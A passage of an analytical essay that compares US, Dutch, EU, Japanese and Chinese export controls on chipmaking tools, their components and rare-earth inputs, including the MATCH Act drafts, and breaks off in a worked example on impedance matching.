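The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the direct product rules together with *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which added 140 entities, all but four of them under China, and revised 14 existing entries. The additions include many of China's best-known toolmakers: Naura and Piotech, which make deposition equipment; ACM Research (Shanghai), which makes cleaning tools; Hwa Tsing, which makes wafer polishers; and Skyverse, which makes inspection equipment. Nine entries have Naura in their names because BIS listed the group's units individually.

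BIS added SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, to the list as one of ten companies it thought likely to help Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, move towards producing advanced chips domestically. It added another group of companies, including Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, for developing lithography technology together with advanced chip factories.

None of these toolmakers has a Footnote 5 mark. BIS gave the mark to nine of the new entries:

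- SwaySure, Shenzhen Pengxinxu, Si'En Qingdao and Wuhan Xinxin, which are chip manufacturers
- a research unit of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker
- the Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing
- the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center
- Zhangjiang Laboratory
- the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

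It also added the mark to seven existing entries, for a total of sixteen. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists affiliates of SMIC, PXW Semiconductor and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua among the sixteen. The Bureau of Industry and Security reserved the mark for organisations involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in developing or producing advanced chips. That criterion follows the part of section 744.23 on chip factories, not the part on toolmaking.

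Naura is on the Entity List without a Footnote 5 designation, which affects what it can buy. Its suppliers need a licence to sell it anything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 goods, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. But a Taiwanese company might sell Naura a vacuum pump that is "specially designed" for an older etching machine, is run by a controller chip and contains no US-origin goods. That pump will usually be outside the EAR, because the Footnote 5 rule does not apply to Naura and the equipment rule does not appear to cover pumps.

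The Taiwanese seller does need a US licence if it knows that Naura will build the pump into a machine that SwaySure has ordered, because the pump is then going into equipment that a marked company is buying. The direct product rules do not cover such foreign components in machines that Naura sells to unmarked factories making older chips. The US rules with the longest reach therefore restrict the supply of tools to China's advanced chip factories much more than the supply of components to its toolmakers.

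The licence terms differ among the marked companies too. BIS presumes denial for most of them. For SwaySure and Pengxinxu, it reviews applications case by case if the goods are outside the more advanced entries. Holland & Knight (2024) reports similar terms for SMIC, with a presumption of denial and case-by-case review for some items. Wuhan Xinxin can receive certain older equipment from 3B991 and 3B992 without a licence under an exception BIS created at the same time. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the equipment isn't making advanced chips. BIS expected about 306 such notifications a year.

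BIS has tried to extend the Footnote 5 designation to subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, would apply Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together own at least 50 percent. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the strictest terms of any listed owner would apply, even if that owner held the smaller stake. If a Footnote 5 company owned 10 percent of a parts maker and another listed company without that designation owned 45 percent, the Footnote 5 rule would cover the parts maker. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs through that date.

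### The objection that every machine contains a chip

Nearly all modern chipmaking machines need chips to work, so critics see almost no limit to the contents test. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* argues that, with Red Flag 26, the rules touch "virtually every piece of SME in the world". It describes the rules as covering tools with US-origin chips. That is true of the de minimis change, but the direct product rules also cover tools with chips that foreign factories made on US-derived equipment, which strengthens the article's argument.

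Anticipating objections, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had limited the Footnote 5 rule in several ways. The rule covers only equipment relevant to making chips of concern, and only sales that involve particular organisations. It generally excludes the allied countries, and companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply, four weeks after the rule took effect. BIS also described the two rules as a modest extension, because the same tools were already restricted when they came from the United States.

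BIS is right on the narrow legal point. A Korean etching tool with the $4 chip is not subject to the EAR under these rules if it goes to a factory in Dresden. It becomes subject only when the seller knows it is going to a restricted country or buyer.

The limits BIS named differ in strength. The product limit is weak because the equipment rule and the Footnote 5 rule together cover most of the chipmaking equipment on the US list. The limit by buyer was strong when only sixteen entries carried the Footnote 5 mark. BIS has since extended the Footnote 5 rule to any factory in Macau or a D:5 country that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, so a seller now has to find out what the factory produces as well as check the buyer's name. The exemption for allies narrows the rules most, because it excludes sales by Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from their home countries. The rules therefore mainly affect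 companies in places like South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and Western companies that ship from plants there.

BIS's reasoning also fits the contents test less well than it fits the other two. BIS defended the test by describing chips as critical components without which the tools could not work. That is true of the chip that operates the gas valves, but the regulation does not require the chip to be critical. A chip that only lights a status display also meets the test, as would any other commodity from a qualifying plant. The de minimis rule, by contrast, counts an American component only if the machine needs it to function. BIS could have added the same condition to the contents test, though sellers would then have had to decide which of a machine's hundreds of chips are essential.

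## How the Netherlands, Japan, the EU and China draft their controls

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers are exempt from most of the US rules on foreign-made tools when they ship from their home countries, so what they may sell to China depends largely on their own governments' laws. Those laws are much shorter than the American ones. They list machines, cover their parts in a single phrase, and have no equivalent of the US rule on toolmaking in China. China wrote the closest copy of that rule to hold back foreign producers of rare earths.

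The reasons governments give explain some of the difference. BIS has said that it wants to slow China's toolmaking industry. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) justifies the Dutch controls on grounds of public security, because the listed machines make chips that could contribute to advanced military applications. Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use exports, lets a member state control goods that the EU's common list omits, but only on grounds of public security or human rights. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has a similar aim. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), a set of slides on its amendments, says they are meant to prevent the diversion of goods to military use. A rule designed to keep a foreign industry from growing would fit badly with either justification.

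### The machines on each list

The Dutch rule is a short regulation with a technical annex. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) is the original version, in the Dutch government gazette, and exporters have needed licences under it since 1 September 2023. The government has replaced the annex three times:

- September 2024: Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) extended the licence requirement to less precise immersion scanners.
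- April 2025: the January 2025 amendment took effect and added machines that inspect and measure wafers, such as systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or less.
- November 2025: the EU took over part of the Dutch list, and the annex shrank to what was left.

The Dutch licensing requirement applies to exports from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU, so the text does not mention China. Officials decide each application individually, and the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states that the measure is not an export ban. According to the January 2025 amendment, very few companies are affected.

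The law firm Baker McKenzie cited press reports in *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* that the Dutch had drafted their list with later EU adoption in mind. The EU adopted part of the list two years later, when the European Commission amended the EU's common list, Annex I to the regulation, on 8 September 2025, with effect from 15 November. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) has a table showing where each Dutch entry went. The most precise immersion scanners, two kinds of deposition tool, a machine for growing silicon layers and EUV pellicles moved to a new EU entry, 3B501, which sits beside the older 3B001. The cleaning tools, seven kinds of deposition tool, the inspection machines and the less precise scanners stayed on the Dutch list.

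The EU list covers immersion scanners with an alignment error of up to 1.5 nanometres, while only the Dutch list covers those with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. If a German chip factory sells a used scanner of the less precise kind to a Chinese buyer, the Dutch regulation doesn't apply, because the machine isn't leaving from the Netherlands. Article 10 of the EU regulation still lets German officials require a licence based on the published Dutch list, but only after they notify the exporter that the goods may be meant for a use that threatens public security.

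Japan added 23 categories of chipmaking tool to its export controls in one step. METI issued the change on 23 May 2023 and it took effect on 23 July, according to the introduction to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an English translation by the American think tank CSIS. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, counts eleven categories for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The controls apply to all destinations. Exporters need an individual licence for about 160 countries, including China, and can use broader standing licences for the rest.

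The Japanese list was longer than the American one in places. BIS had created an entry for advanced deposition tools, 3B090, in October 2022. According to CISTEC, one of the eleven Japanese deposition categories covered at least 95 percent of that entry, and the other ten had no counterpart in it. METI then revised the thresholds in seven of the 23 categories from September 2024, citing other countries' latest rules and the need for a level playing field, and added electron microscopes that photograph the layers of a chip. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) describes further changes made in May 2025 as partly following agreements in groups such as Wassenaar.

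The US, Dutch and Japanese lists all use a limit of 45 nanometres for lithography, but they calculate the figure differently. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026) reproduces the older Japanese paragraph, which multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at 50 nanometres, so this paragraph doesn't cover it. The US and Dutch entries multiply by 0.25 instead, which gives 35.7 nanometres for the same scanner, so they do cover it. The factor of 0.35 comes from the Wassenaar list. With that factor, a scanner would need an aperture above 1.5 to be covered, and no immersion lens on the market has one. Japan kept the old formula and added a separate paragraph in 2023 to cover immersion scanners.

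### Parts, spare parts and repairs

Dutch entry 3B801 covers the machines it lists "en speciaal ontworpen onderdelen en toebehoren daarvoor" (and specially designed parts and accessories for them). *Onderdeel* is the everyday Dutch word for any piece of a machine, so the Dutch text has no obvious equivalent of the US distinction between a component, which US entry 3B001 covers, and a single-piece part, which it ordinarily doesn't. A ceramic ring made only for a listed deposition chamber may therefore need a licence to be exported from the Netherlands but not from the United States.

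EU law also lacks the American procedure for deciding whether a part is "specially designed". Regulation 2021/821 doesn't define the phrase, so a Dutch supplier has no list of releases to work through. The supplier has to judge whether the part was really made for the listed machine, and can ask the authorities if unsure. This is simpler than the American procedure, but it gives less certainty to a supplier whose pump fits several kinds of tool.

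The Dutch text treats parts for repairing a machine and parts for building one the same way. A replacement assembly made specially for a listed scanner needs a licence whether the customer is a chip factory or a rival toolmaker. A standard valve doesn't need a licence for either customer unless another entry names it. Under the US toolmaking rule, by contrast, the need for a licence depends on the customer's purpose.

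The Dutch list also covers know-how for repairs. Staatscourant lists technology that is "noodzakelijk" ("required") for the development, production or use of most machines in 3B801, and software specially designed for the same purposes. The annex takes its definitions from the EU regulation, in which "use" includes repairs, much as in the US rules, and "required" limits the control to knowledge responsible for the listed performance. Instructions for recalibrating a scanner's alignment system would probably be covered, but a guide to replacing its door hinges would not. Since 1 April 2025 the Dutch regulation has also been based on the Strategic Services Act, which suits a rule that covers more than the export of goods.

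The annex has gaps that are hard to explain as policy. Entry 3B802, on inspection and measuring machines, doesn't mention parts, and no software or technology entry refers to it. A Dutch company needs a licence to export a listed inspection machine to China, but this annex doesn't require one for parts made only for that machine or for the drawings needed to build it. If drawings matter more than finished machines, as the Bucy task force argued in 1976, the annex controls the less important of the two. The explanatory notes give no reason for the difference.

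Upgrades get closer attention. Paragraph 3B801.f.7 covers equipment designed or modified to raise the output of a listed immersion scanner by at least 1 percent. A licence officer therefore reviews an add-on that lets a Chinese factory process 253 wafers an hour instead of 250, even if it doesn't help the scanner print finer features. The paragraph also covers upgrades to the precise scanners that have moved to the EU list, so a machine and its upgrade can fall under different laws.

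The Japanese order has the broadest wording. It covers listed manufacturing and test equipment "又はこれらの部分品若しくは附属品", or "parts or accessories of these", according to CISTEC's 2026 text. The phrase has no equivalent of "specially designed", so read literally it covers even a screw. It also applies to test equipment, which the Dutch wording leaves out. Exporters rely on METI's interpretive notices to make such wording workable. Under METI's *輸出貿易管理令の運用について* (2024), for example, if a listed chip or sensor was specially designed for another listed product, officials classify it under that product's entry, along with any chip or sensor that has the same functional characteristics. A US supplier can often get a part released from control because an identical part is used in an unlisted product, whereas this notice places a similar part under the same entry as the specially designed one.

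### Machines that make tools

All three systems control some precision machines that an optics or toolmaking workshop would need, because the Wassenaar list includes them. The EU's 2B002 covers the same polishing machines for non-spherical optics as the US entry with that number. The EU added metal 3D printers in November 2025, but the Netherlands had controlled them nationally since Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024). A toolmaker could use such a printer to make a gas manifold or a cooled wafer holder. These entries apply to machine-building generally.

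Entries specifically for inputs to chipmaking tools are rarer. The Dutch list of January 2025 included EUV pellicles, the films that protect a scanner's mask, but not the machines that make them. Japan and the United States both list those machines. Japan's lithography entry also covers beam machines that write masks. The machine must be "designed so that it can" make masks, a phrase that combines the two tests American drafters had tried one after the other.

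Japanese companies were unsure what the pellicle category covered. In its comments on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２―各論）* (2023), CISTEC told METI that exporters understood the category to mean equipment used exclusively (*sen'yō*) for EUV pellicles. It asked whether a machine that also makes pellicles for older 193-nanometre scanners would fall outside the category. It asked the same about machines that coat wafers with EUV resist, a light-sensitive film, and then bake and develop it.

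That word determines what the category covers. If only exclusive equipment counts, a maker can take its machine out of the category by showing that it also handles the older films, which many machines could do with little change. If shared equipment counts too, the category covers machines that factories have used for years on chips nobody wants to restrict. The US entry for pellicle machines has the same weakness.

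### Goods on no list

The American and allied systems differ most in how they treat ordinary parts. Article 4 of the EU regulation, usually called the catch-all clause, can require a licence for goods that are not on the control list. It applies when the authorities tell an exporter that the goods may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must inform the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

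The military part of the catch-all clause is recursive because it covers production and test equipment, and components for that equipment, if the buyer will use them to make weapons. It doesn't cover equipment and components for making chips in the same way. A Dutch firm that sells standard valves to a Shanghai maker of etching machines therefore has no duty under Article 4 merely because it knows what the valves are for. It would have one only if it knew, or the authorities told it, of a military purpose further along the supply chain.

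Even then, a supplier could argue that the military part doesn't cover China. The regulation counts only arms embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the EU Council, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or by the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by European leaders, which is none of these.

Japan's rule on unlisted goods also concerns weapons, and it doesn't apply to a group of trusted countries. South Korea joined that group in July 2023, two days before the controls on the 23 categories took effect, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). China isn't in the group, so a Japanese exporter of ordinary valves has to consider whether a Chinese buyer might use them for weapons, but not whether the buyer builds etching machines.

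An American supplier therefore needs a licence to sell a bellows-sealed valve to a Chinese toolmaker, while a Dutch or Japanese competitor ordinarily doesn't. Each government's position is consistent with its stated reasons, but the US rule works only to the extent that those competitors can't or won't fill the order. The Dutch, EU and Japanese rules aren't written to stop them.

### China's controls on building a rare-earth industry

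Small amounts of the rare earth metals dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength when hot. Such magnets drive the motors in cars, in missiles and in the moving stages of lithography scanners. Some sputtering machines also use targets that contain rare earths. China dominates the refining of rare earths and the manufacture of the magnets.

Since April 2025, Notice 18 from China's Ministry of Commerce (*商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 18 号*, 2025) has required licences to export certain rare-earth metals, alloys, targets and magnets. A foreign government can respond by building its own refineries and magnet factories, just as China responded to chip controls by building chip factories. On 9 October 2025, China issued rules to make that harder. In *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, a guide by Chinese lawyers, 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) count six notices in the package and describe it as extending from raw materials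 to production equipment and goods made abroad.

*商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025), or Notice 56, from China's Ministry of Commerce, controls rare-earth equipment. The 26 paragraphs of its main entry, 2B902, cover the whole industry, from centrifuges that separate the metals in solution to furnaces that sinter magnets and saws that cut them. The notice also covers ores and the chemicals used in separation. For three kinds of machine, it lists specific parts: stirrers, paddles and motors for precipitation tanks; cables, copper rollers, crucibles and cooling systems for casting furnaces; and valves and gas manifolds for furnaces that break up magnet alloy with hydrogen.

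A control can also list the parts it covers, so that a supplier doesn't have to interpret "specially designed". Parts for the other machines are not controlled. But one paragraph of the notice covers motors with an output of 5.5 to 37 kilowatts for use in a listed tank, and all kinds of factories use motors of that size, so an exporter still has to know what the motor is for. An exporter whose goods come close to a listed specification also has to declare that they are not controlled and state their exact parameters, and customs officers can hold the shipment while they check.

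China's Ministry of Commerce controls exports of rare-earth know-how through Notice 62, *レアアース関連技術に対する輸出管理実施の決定* (2025, Japanese translation). The notice lists technology for mining, separating and smelting rare earths, for making magnets and for recycling, as well as technology for assembling, commissioning, maintaining, repairing and upgrading the production lines. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if they know that these will be used in rare-earth production abroad or will substantially assist it.

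That last provision resembles the first version of the US toolmaking rule, which BIS narrowed to listed goods after a year. The Chinese text has no such limit. It also covers repairs, which the US toolmaking rule does not, so a Chinese technician would need a licence to repair a separation plant in Malaysia.

### Foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths

China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) is the most far-reaching of the October rules. It requires companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before they ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. The goods are rare-earth magnets and targets, and parts, components and modules that contain the magnets. Notice 61 has three tests, any one of which is enough:

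- The item was made abroad, and listed rare earths of Chinese origin make up at least 0.1 percent of its value.
- Someone made the item abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet making or recycling.
- The item itself originated in China.

In the test based on technology, the Chinese text of the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025) attaches the words "originating in China" to the technology, but the English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes Chinese-origin rare earths part of the test. Under the Chinese text, a magnet made in Vietnam from Australian ore could need a Chinese licence if the factory used a Chinese process. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, compares this test to the US foreign direct product rule. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the notice, like the US Affiliates Rule, also covers subsidiaries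 in which restricted companies hold at least 50 percent. In the questions and answers translated in SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), the ministry defended controls on dual-use rare earths as common international practice.

The notice sets a presumption of refusal for foreign military users, for companies on China's restricted lists and for weapons uses. It provides for case-by-case decisions, not the ban some summaries suggest, where the goods will be used to develop or produce logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. The same treatment applies to the production equipment, test equipment and materials for making those chips, and to research on artificial intelligence with potential military uses. JETRO asks how this review would differ from ordinary licensing, which the notice doesn't explain. One difference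 clear from the text is that applicants would have had to identify advanced chipmaking as the end use, which would have given Chinese officials a detailed picture of foreign toolmakers' supply chains.

China's drafters also had to decide how far down the supply chain their control would reach, and they set the limit as a percentage of value. Only the listed rare earths count towards the 0.1 percent, so a motor worth €40,000 reaches the threshold with €40 of dysprosium. A scanner priced at €60 million would need €60,000 of listed rare earths. The control therefore tends to stop applying as components are built into more expensive products. The US de minimis rule has the same effect, but its usual threshold is 25 percent.

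The notice's declaration of compliance might have extended the control beyond the items on its list. Each seller has to give the next one this declaration, which is based on a model in the appendix. Under the model, any independently usable product built from the item is also covered if its Chinese rare-earth content exceeds 0.1 percent of its value. A complete machine fits that description, though the list covers only parts, components and modules. In the US entry 3B001, the explanation of a rule was similarly broader than the regulation.

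### What became of the October rules

China suspended the rules within a month, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in South Korea. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025) suspended six notices, including the three described here, from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026. The equipment controls in Notice 56 were due to start on 8 November, so they were suspended before they took effect. So were the two tests in Notice 61 for foreign-made goods, which were due to start on 1 December. Notice 62 and the part of Notice 61 on goods that originated in China had been in force since 9 October, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* (2025).

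On 9 November 2026, as the one-year suspension was ending, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider trade truce between the two countries is due to expire the same day. As of early December 2026, the rules therefore remain enacted but not in force, and foreign magnet makers can count on that for only about five more weeks. China has also warned of countermeasures against the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

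China has also paused a separate ban on shipping gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. It still requires licences for exports of these minerals in general, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Notice 18 also remains in force, so a Chinese magnet that contains dysprosium still needs a licence to leave China. Electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets are exempt, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. Notice 61 would have extended the controls one step beyond the magnet.

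### The same motor under each system

The table compares the texts in force in early December 2026 and marks China's suspended rules. It leaves out the general precision machines that all Wassenaar members control.

| | Machines listed | Words that cover parts | Inputs to toolmaking listed by name | End-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most chipmaking tools, old and new | "Specially designed" components; in some entries also parts | EUV pellicle machines, mask writers | Listed goods for toolmaking in China or by Chinese firms |
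| Netherlands | Some scanners and some cleaning, deposition and inspection tools | Specially designed parts, except for inspection tools | Upgrades that raise a scanner's output | EU clause |
| EU | Wassenaar tools, the most precise immersion scanners and some others | Specially designed components (3B001) | Mask writers | Weapons, and military use in embargoed countries |
| Japan | Wassenaar tools and 23 further categories | Parts or accessories, with no qualifier | EUV pellicle machines, mask writers | Weapons |
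| China | Rare-earth processing machines (suspended) | Named parts for three machines (suspended) | Know-how for rare-earth production lines (suspended) | Anything that assists foreign rare-earth production (suspended) |

In a hypothetical case, a Shanghai company that is trying to build its own scanner orders a motor that moves the wafer stage of an immersion scanner. The motor's maker designed it only for that scanner, which has an alignment error of 2 nanometres. The motor costs €40,000 and contains magnets with €60 of Chinese dysprosium.

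A Dutch maker needs a licence because the scanner is in 3B801.f.6 and the motor is a specially designed part of it. The buyer's plans don't affect whether a licence is required, but officials will consider them when deciding whether to grant one.

If the maker is German, the EU list doesn't require a licence, because its entry for immersion scanners ends at 1.5 nanometres. Even if the maker knows exactly what the buyer is building, it has no duty under the catch-all clause unless the purpose is military. German authorities could notify the maker and apply the Dutch entry under Article 10, or Germany could have its own national control.

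A Japanese maker of the motor needs an individual licence, because Japan has listed scanners of this kind since July 2023 and the order covers their parts. An American maker would go through the "specially designed" test, as the maker of the radio-frequency generator did, and the motor would probably stay controlled because it has no other use.

The sale to Shanghai would need only the Dutch licence even if the October rules came back, because Notice 61 does not cover goods going to China. An identical motor sent to a factory in Taiwan as a spare part also needs the Dutch licence, which applies to every destination outside the EU. If the suspension ended, that motor would need a Chinese licence as well, because dysprosium makes up 0.15 percent of its value. Chinese officials would decide the case individually if the factory makes 14-nanometre or more advanced chips.

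## The proposal to control tool components countrywide

An American company that sells a standard valve to China needs a licence under the toolmaking rule only if it knows that the valve will help to build a chipmaking tool. If BIS imposed a countrywide control on the valve, the company would need a licence to sell it to anyone in China, whether a dairy in Harbin or an etching-tool maker in Shanghai. Officials investigating a suspicious sale would have to prove what the company shipped and where, but not what it knew about the buyer.

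Countrywide controls would make concealment harder. Under an end-use rule, a toolmaker can order through a distributor that claims to supply solar-cell plants, and the seller breaks no law if it has no reason to doubt the claim. Under a countrywide rule, the seller needs a licence whatever the distributor claims, though a convincing false claim might still persuade BIS to grant one.

The drawback of a countrywide control is that many harmless sales would need a licence. Suppose Chinese customers buy 10,000 radio-frequency generators a year, of which toolmakers buy 2,000. All 10,000 would need a licence. BIS could exempt weaker models by setting a power threshold, but a threshold can't distinguish a generator used in an etching tool from an identical one used in a machine that coats window glass.

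The United States already controls components countrywide if they are "specially designed" for the advanced tools in 3B001. The generator is not covered because the same model is also used in an unlisted machine. To cover it, BIS would have to write an entry that describes the generator by its performance, and that entry would also have effects outside China. The Malaysian deposition machine described earlier was outside US law because controlled American goods made up only 18 percent of its value. If its generators needed a licence for China, that share would rise to 30 percent, above the 25 percent limit, and the whole machine would be subject to US law.

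### McGuire's testimony

In November 2025 a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. One witness, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argued that US controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking but that allied companies were filling many of the gaps.

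Components were one of those gaps. According to McGuire, US allies restrict a component only if it is specially designed for a tool they control countrywide. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing vendors' products. A Chinese company that cannot buy an American generator may therefore be able to use a Japanese one without much redesign.

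McGuire's main proposal was countrywide control of every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. All advanced chip factories use that size, so the rule would cover every machine that matters for advanced chips. Most factories making chips of the 90-nanometre generation or newer also use 300-millimetre tools, so the rule would severely affect ordinary Chinese chipmaking too. McGuire saw this as a benefit because he also wanted to stop China from dominating the market for older chips. He argued that countrywide controls are fairly easy to apply and leave far fewer openings for diversion than controls on named companies.

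For components, however, McGuire proposed a rule based on the buyer. BIS would give every Chinese toolmaker a Footnote 5 designation and suspend the exemptions for 33 allied countries until they matched US controls. A Taiwanese or Japanese company would then need a US licence to sell Naura a pump containing a chip, but could still sell the same pump to a Chinese maker of display panels without one. He did not explain why he chose this over a countrywide rule for components. One plausible reason is that a 300-millimetre etching tool has few uses outside a chip factory, whereas a pump has many.

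McGuire's evidence that such rules work is thin. He noted that US toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the December 2024 direct product rules. But BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, so the listings may have caused as much of the fall as the rules did.

### The Select Committee's report

McGuire endorsed all nine recommendations in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report that the House Select Committee on the CCP had published a month earlier. The report grew out of letters that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, sent to the five largest toolmakers. The two warned that China was stockpiling equipment and, by some reports, buying more of it than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined. The companies supplied sales data, from which the committee calculated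 that they had sold $38 billion of products and services to China in 2024. That was 39 percent of their revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022.

These letters and figures concern tools and their servicing. The case for export controls on components rests on a forecast that China will want its toolmakers to control the parts they depend on, as it already wants its chipmakers to control their tools. The committee gave optics as an example because Chinese toolmakers have nothing as good as Zeiss's lenses and mirrors.

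The committee recommended countrywide controls on tools, and on "related components and consumables", that are useful for logic chips of up to 40 nanometres and for advanced memory. It separately recommended restricting components that are important for producing tools, and regularly asking the industry which ones are critical. Asking regularly would help BIS keep up as Chinese suppliers improve. But the companies it asks would have an interest in the answer, because a supplier gains if BIS concludes that its own product is easy to replace and a competitor's is not.

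The committee also had some evidence against relying on lists of companies. It found that Lam Research may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that replaced them. The United States restricted the newer companies only later. A countrywide control would have covered both groups from the start.

### Four versions of the MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would require US agencies to identify "chokepoint" tools and components, meaning those that China cannot make well or in quantity. The agencies would then press allied governments to control exports of these items to all of China. If an ally missed a deadline for doing so, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports. McGuire had proposed the opposite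 order, with US controls first and exemptions later for countries that matched them.

The proposal has four public texts. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to approve a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June Baumgartner offered another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

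| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee, 22 April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of tool named | Immersion scanners, through-silicon via tools, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools | The same four | Immersion scanners, by list entry | Immersion scanners, by list entry |
| Components named for assessment | None | None | Six kinds | The same six |
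| Servicing at restricted Chinese sites | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

Through-silicon via tools make the vertical connections in stacked chips, and cryogenic etchers cool the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes. The two House revisions no longer name these machines, but they still cover everything in 3B001 and 3B002. They also cover the scanners in one paragraph of 3B993 without applying one of its parameters, which appears to be the limit on alignment error. If so, the minimum list includes every immersion scanner, whatever its alignment error.

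All four texts exempt chip factories in China from the countrywide controls if the factories already exist when the bill becomes law and foreign companies own and operate them. A South Korean company could keep equipping its existing Chinese plant, but the exemption would not cover a new one.

The House bill as introduced was broader in other ways. It named fifteen Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers, as warranting comprehensive controls. It also restricted any site ever owned by certain categories of Chinese companies, including all toolmakers, and any site belonging to their partners in joint research agreements. The committee dropped the names and most of these grounds for restricting sites.

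One clause changed between versions in ways that matter for components. The April bills covered all tools, materials and software that needed a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". North Korea is a country of concern, and American exporters need a licence to send almost anything there. Read literally, the clause therefore covered every chipmaking tool subject to the EAR, even one designed in the 1990s, which the sponsors probably didn't intend.

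The U.S. House of Representatives committee text changed the clause to cover software, subsystems, parts and components that "enable production of or are incorporated into" tools under licence. This wording is the most explicitly recursive in the four texts. It could cover the rotary sensor in a machine that polishes scanner mirrors, because the sensor helps to produce the mirror and therefore the scanner. The toolmaking rule can also cover that sensor, but only if its seller knows what the machine will polish. The June text dropped the whole clause.

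### Components the agencies would assess

The two later House texts tell the agencies to assess which tools and components are chokepoints, "such as" six kinds of component:

- **Electrostatic chucks** hold the wafer flat with an electric charge and help to control its temperature.
- **Deep-ultraviolet light sources** are the lasers that supply the light in immersion and older scanners.
- **Radio-frequency power generators** create the plasma in etching and deposition tools.
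- **Impedance matching networks** sit between the generator and the plasma chamber.
- **Optics** include the lenses and mirrors that shape the light.
- **Lasers** form a category of their own, separate from the light sources.

The matching network is the least familiar of these. A generator delivers power well only to a load with the same electrical resistance as its own, usually 50 ohms. If the plasma behaves like a 5-ohm resistor, the share of power that bounces back is

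((50 − 5) ÷ (50 + 5))² ≈ 0.67

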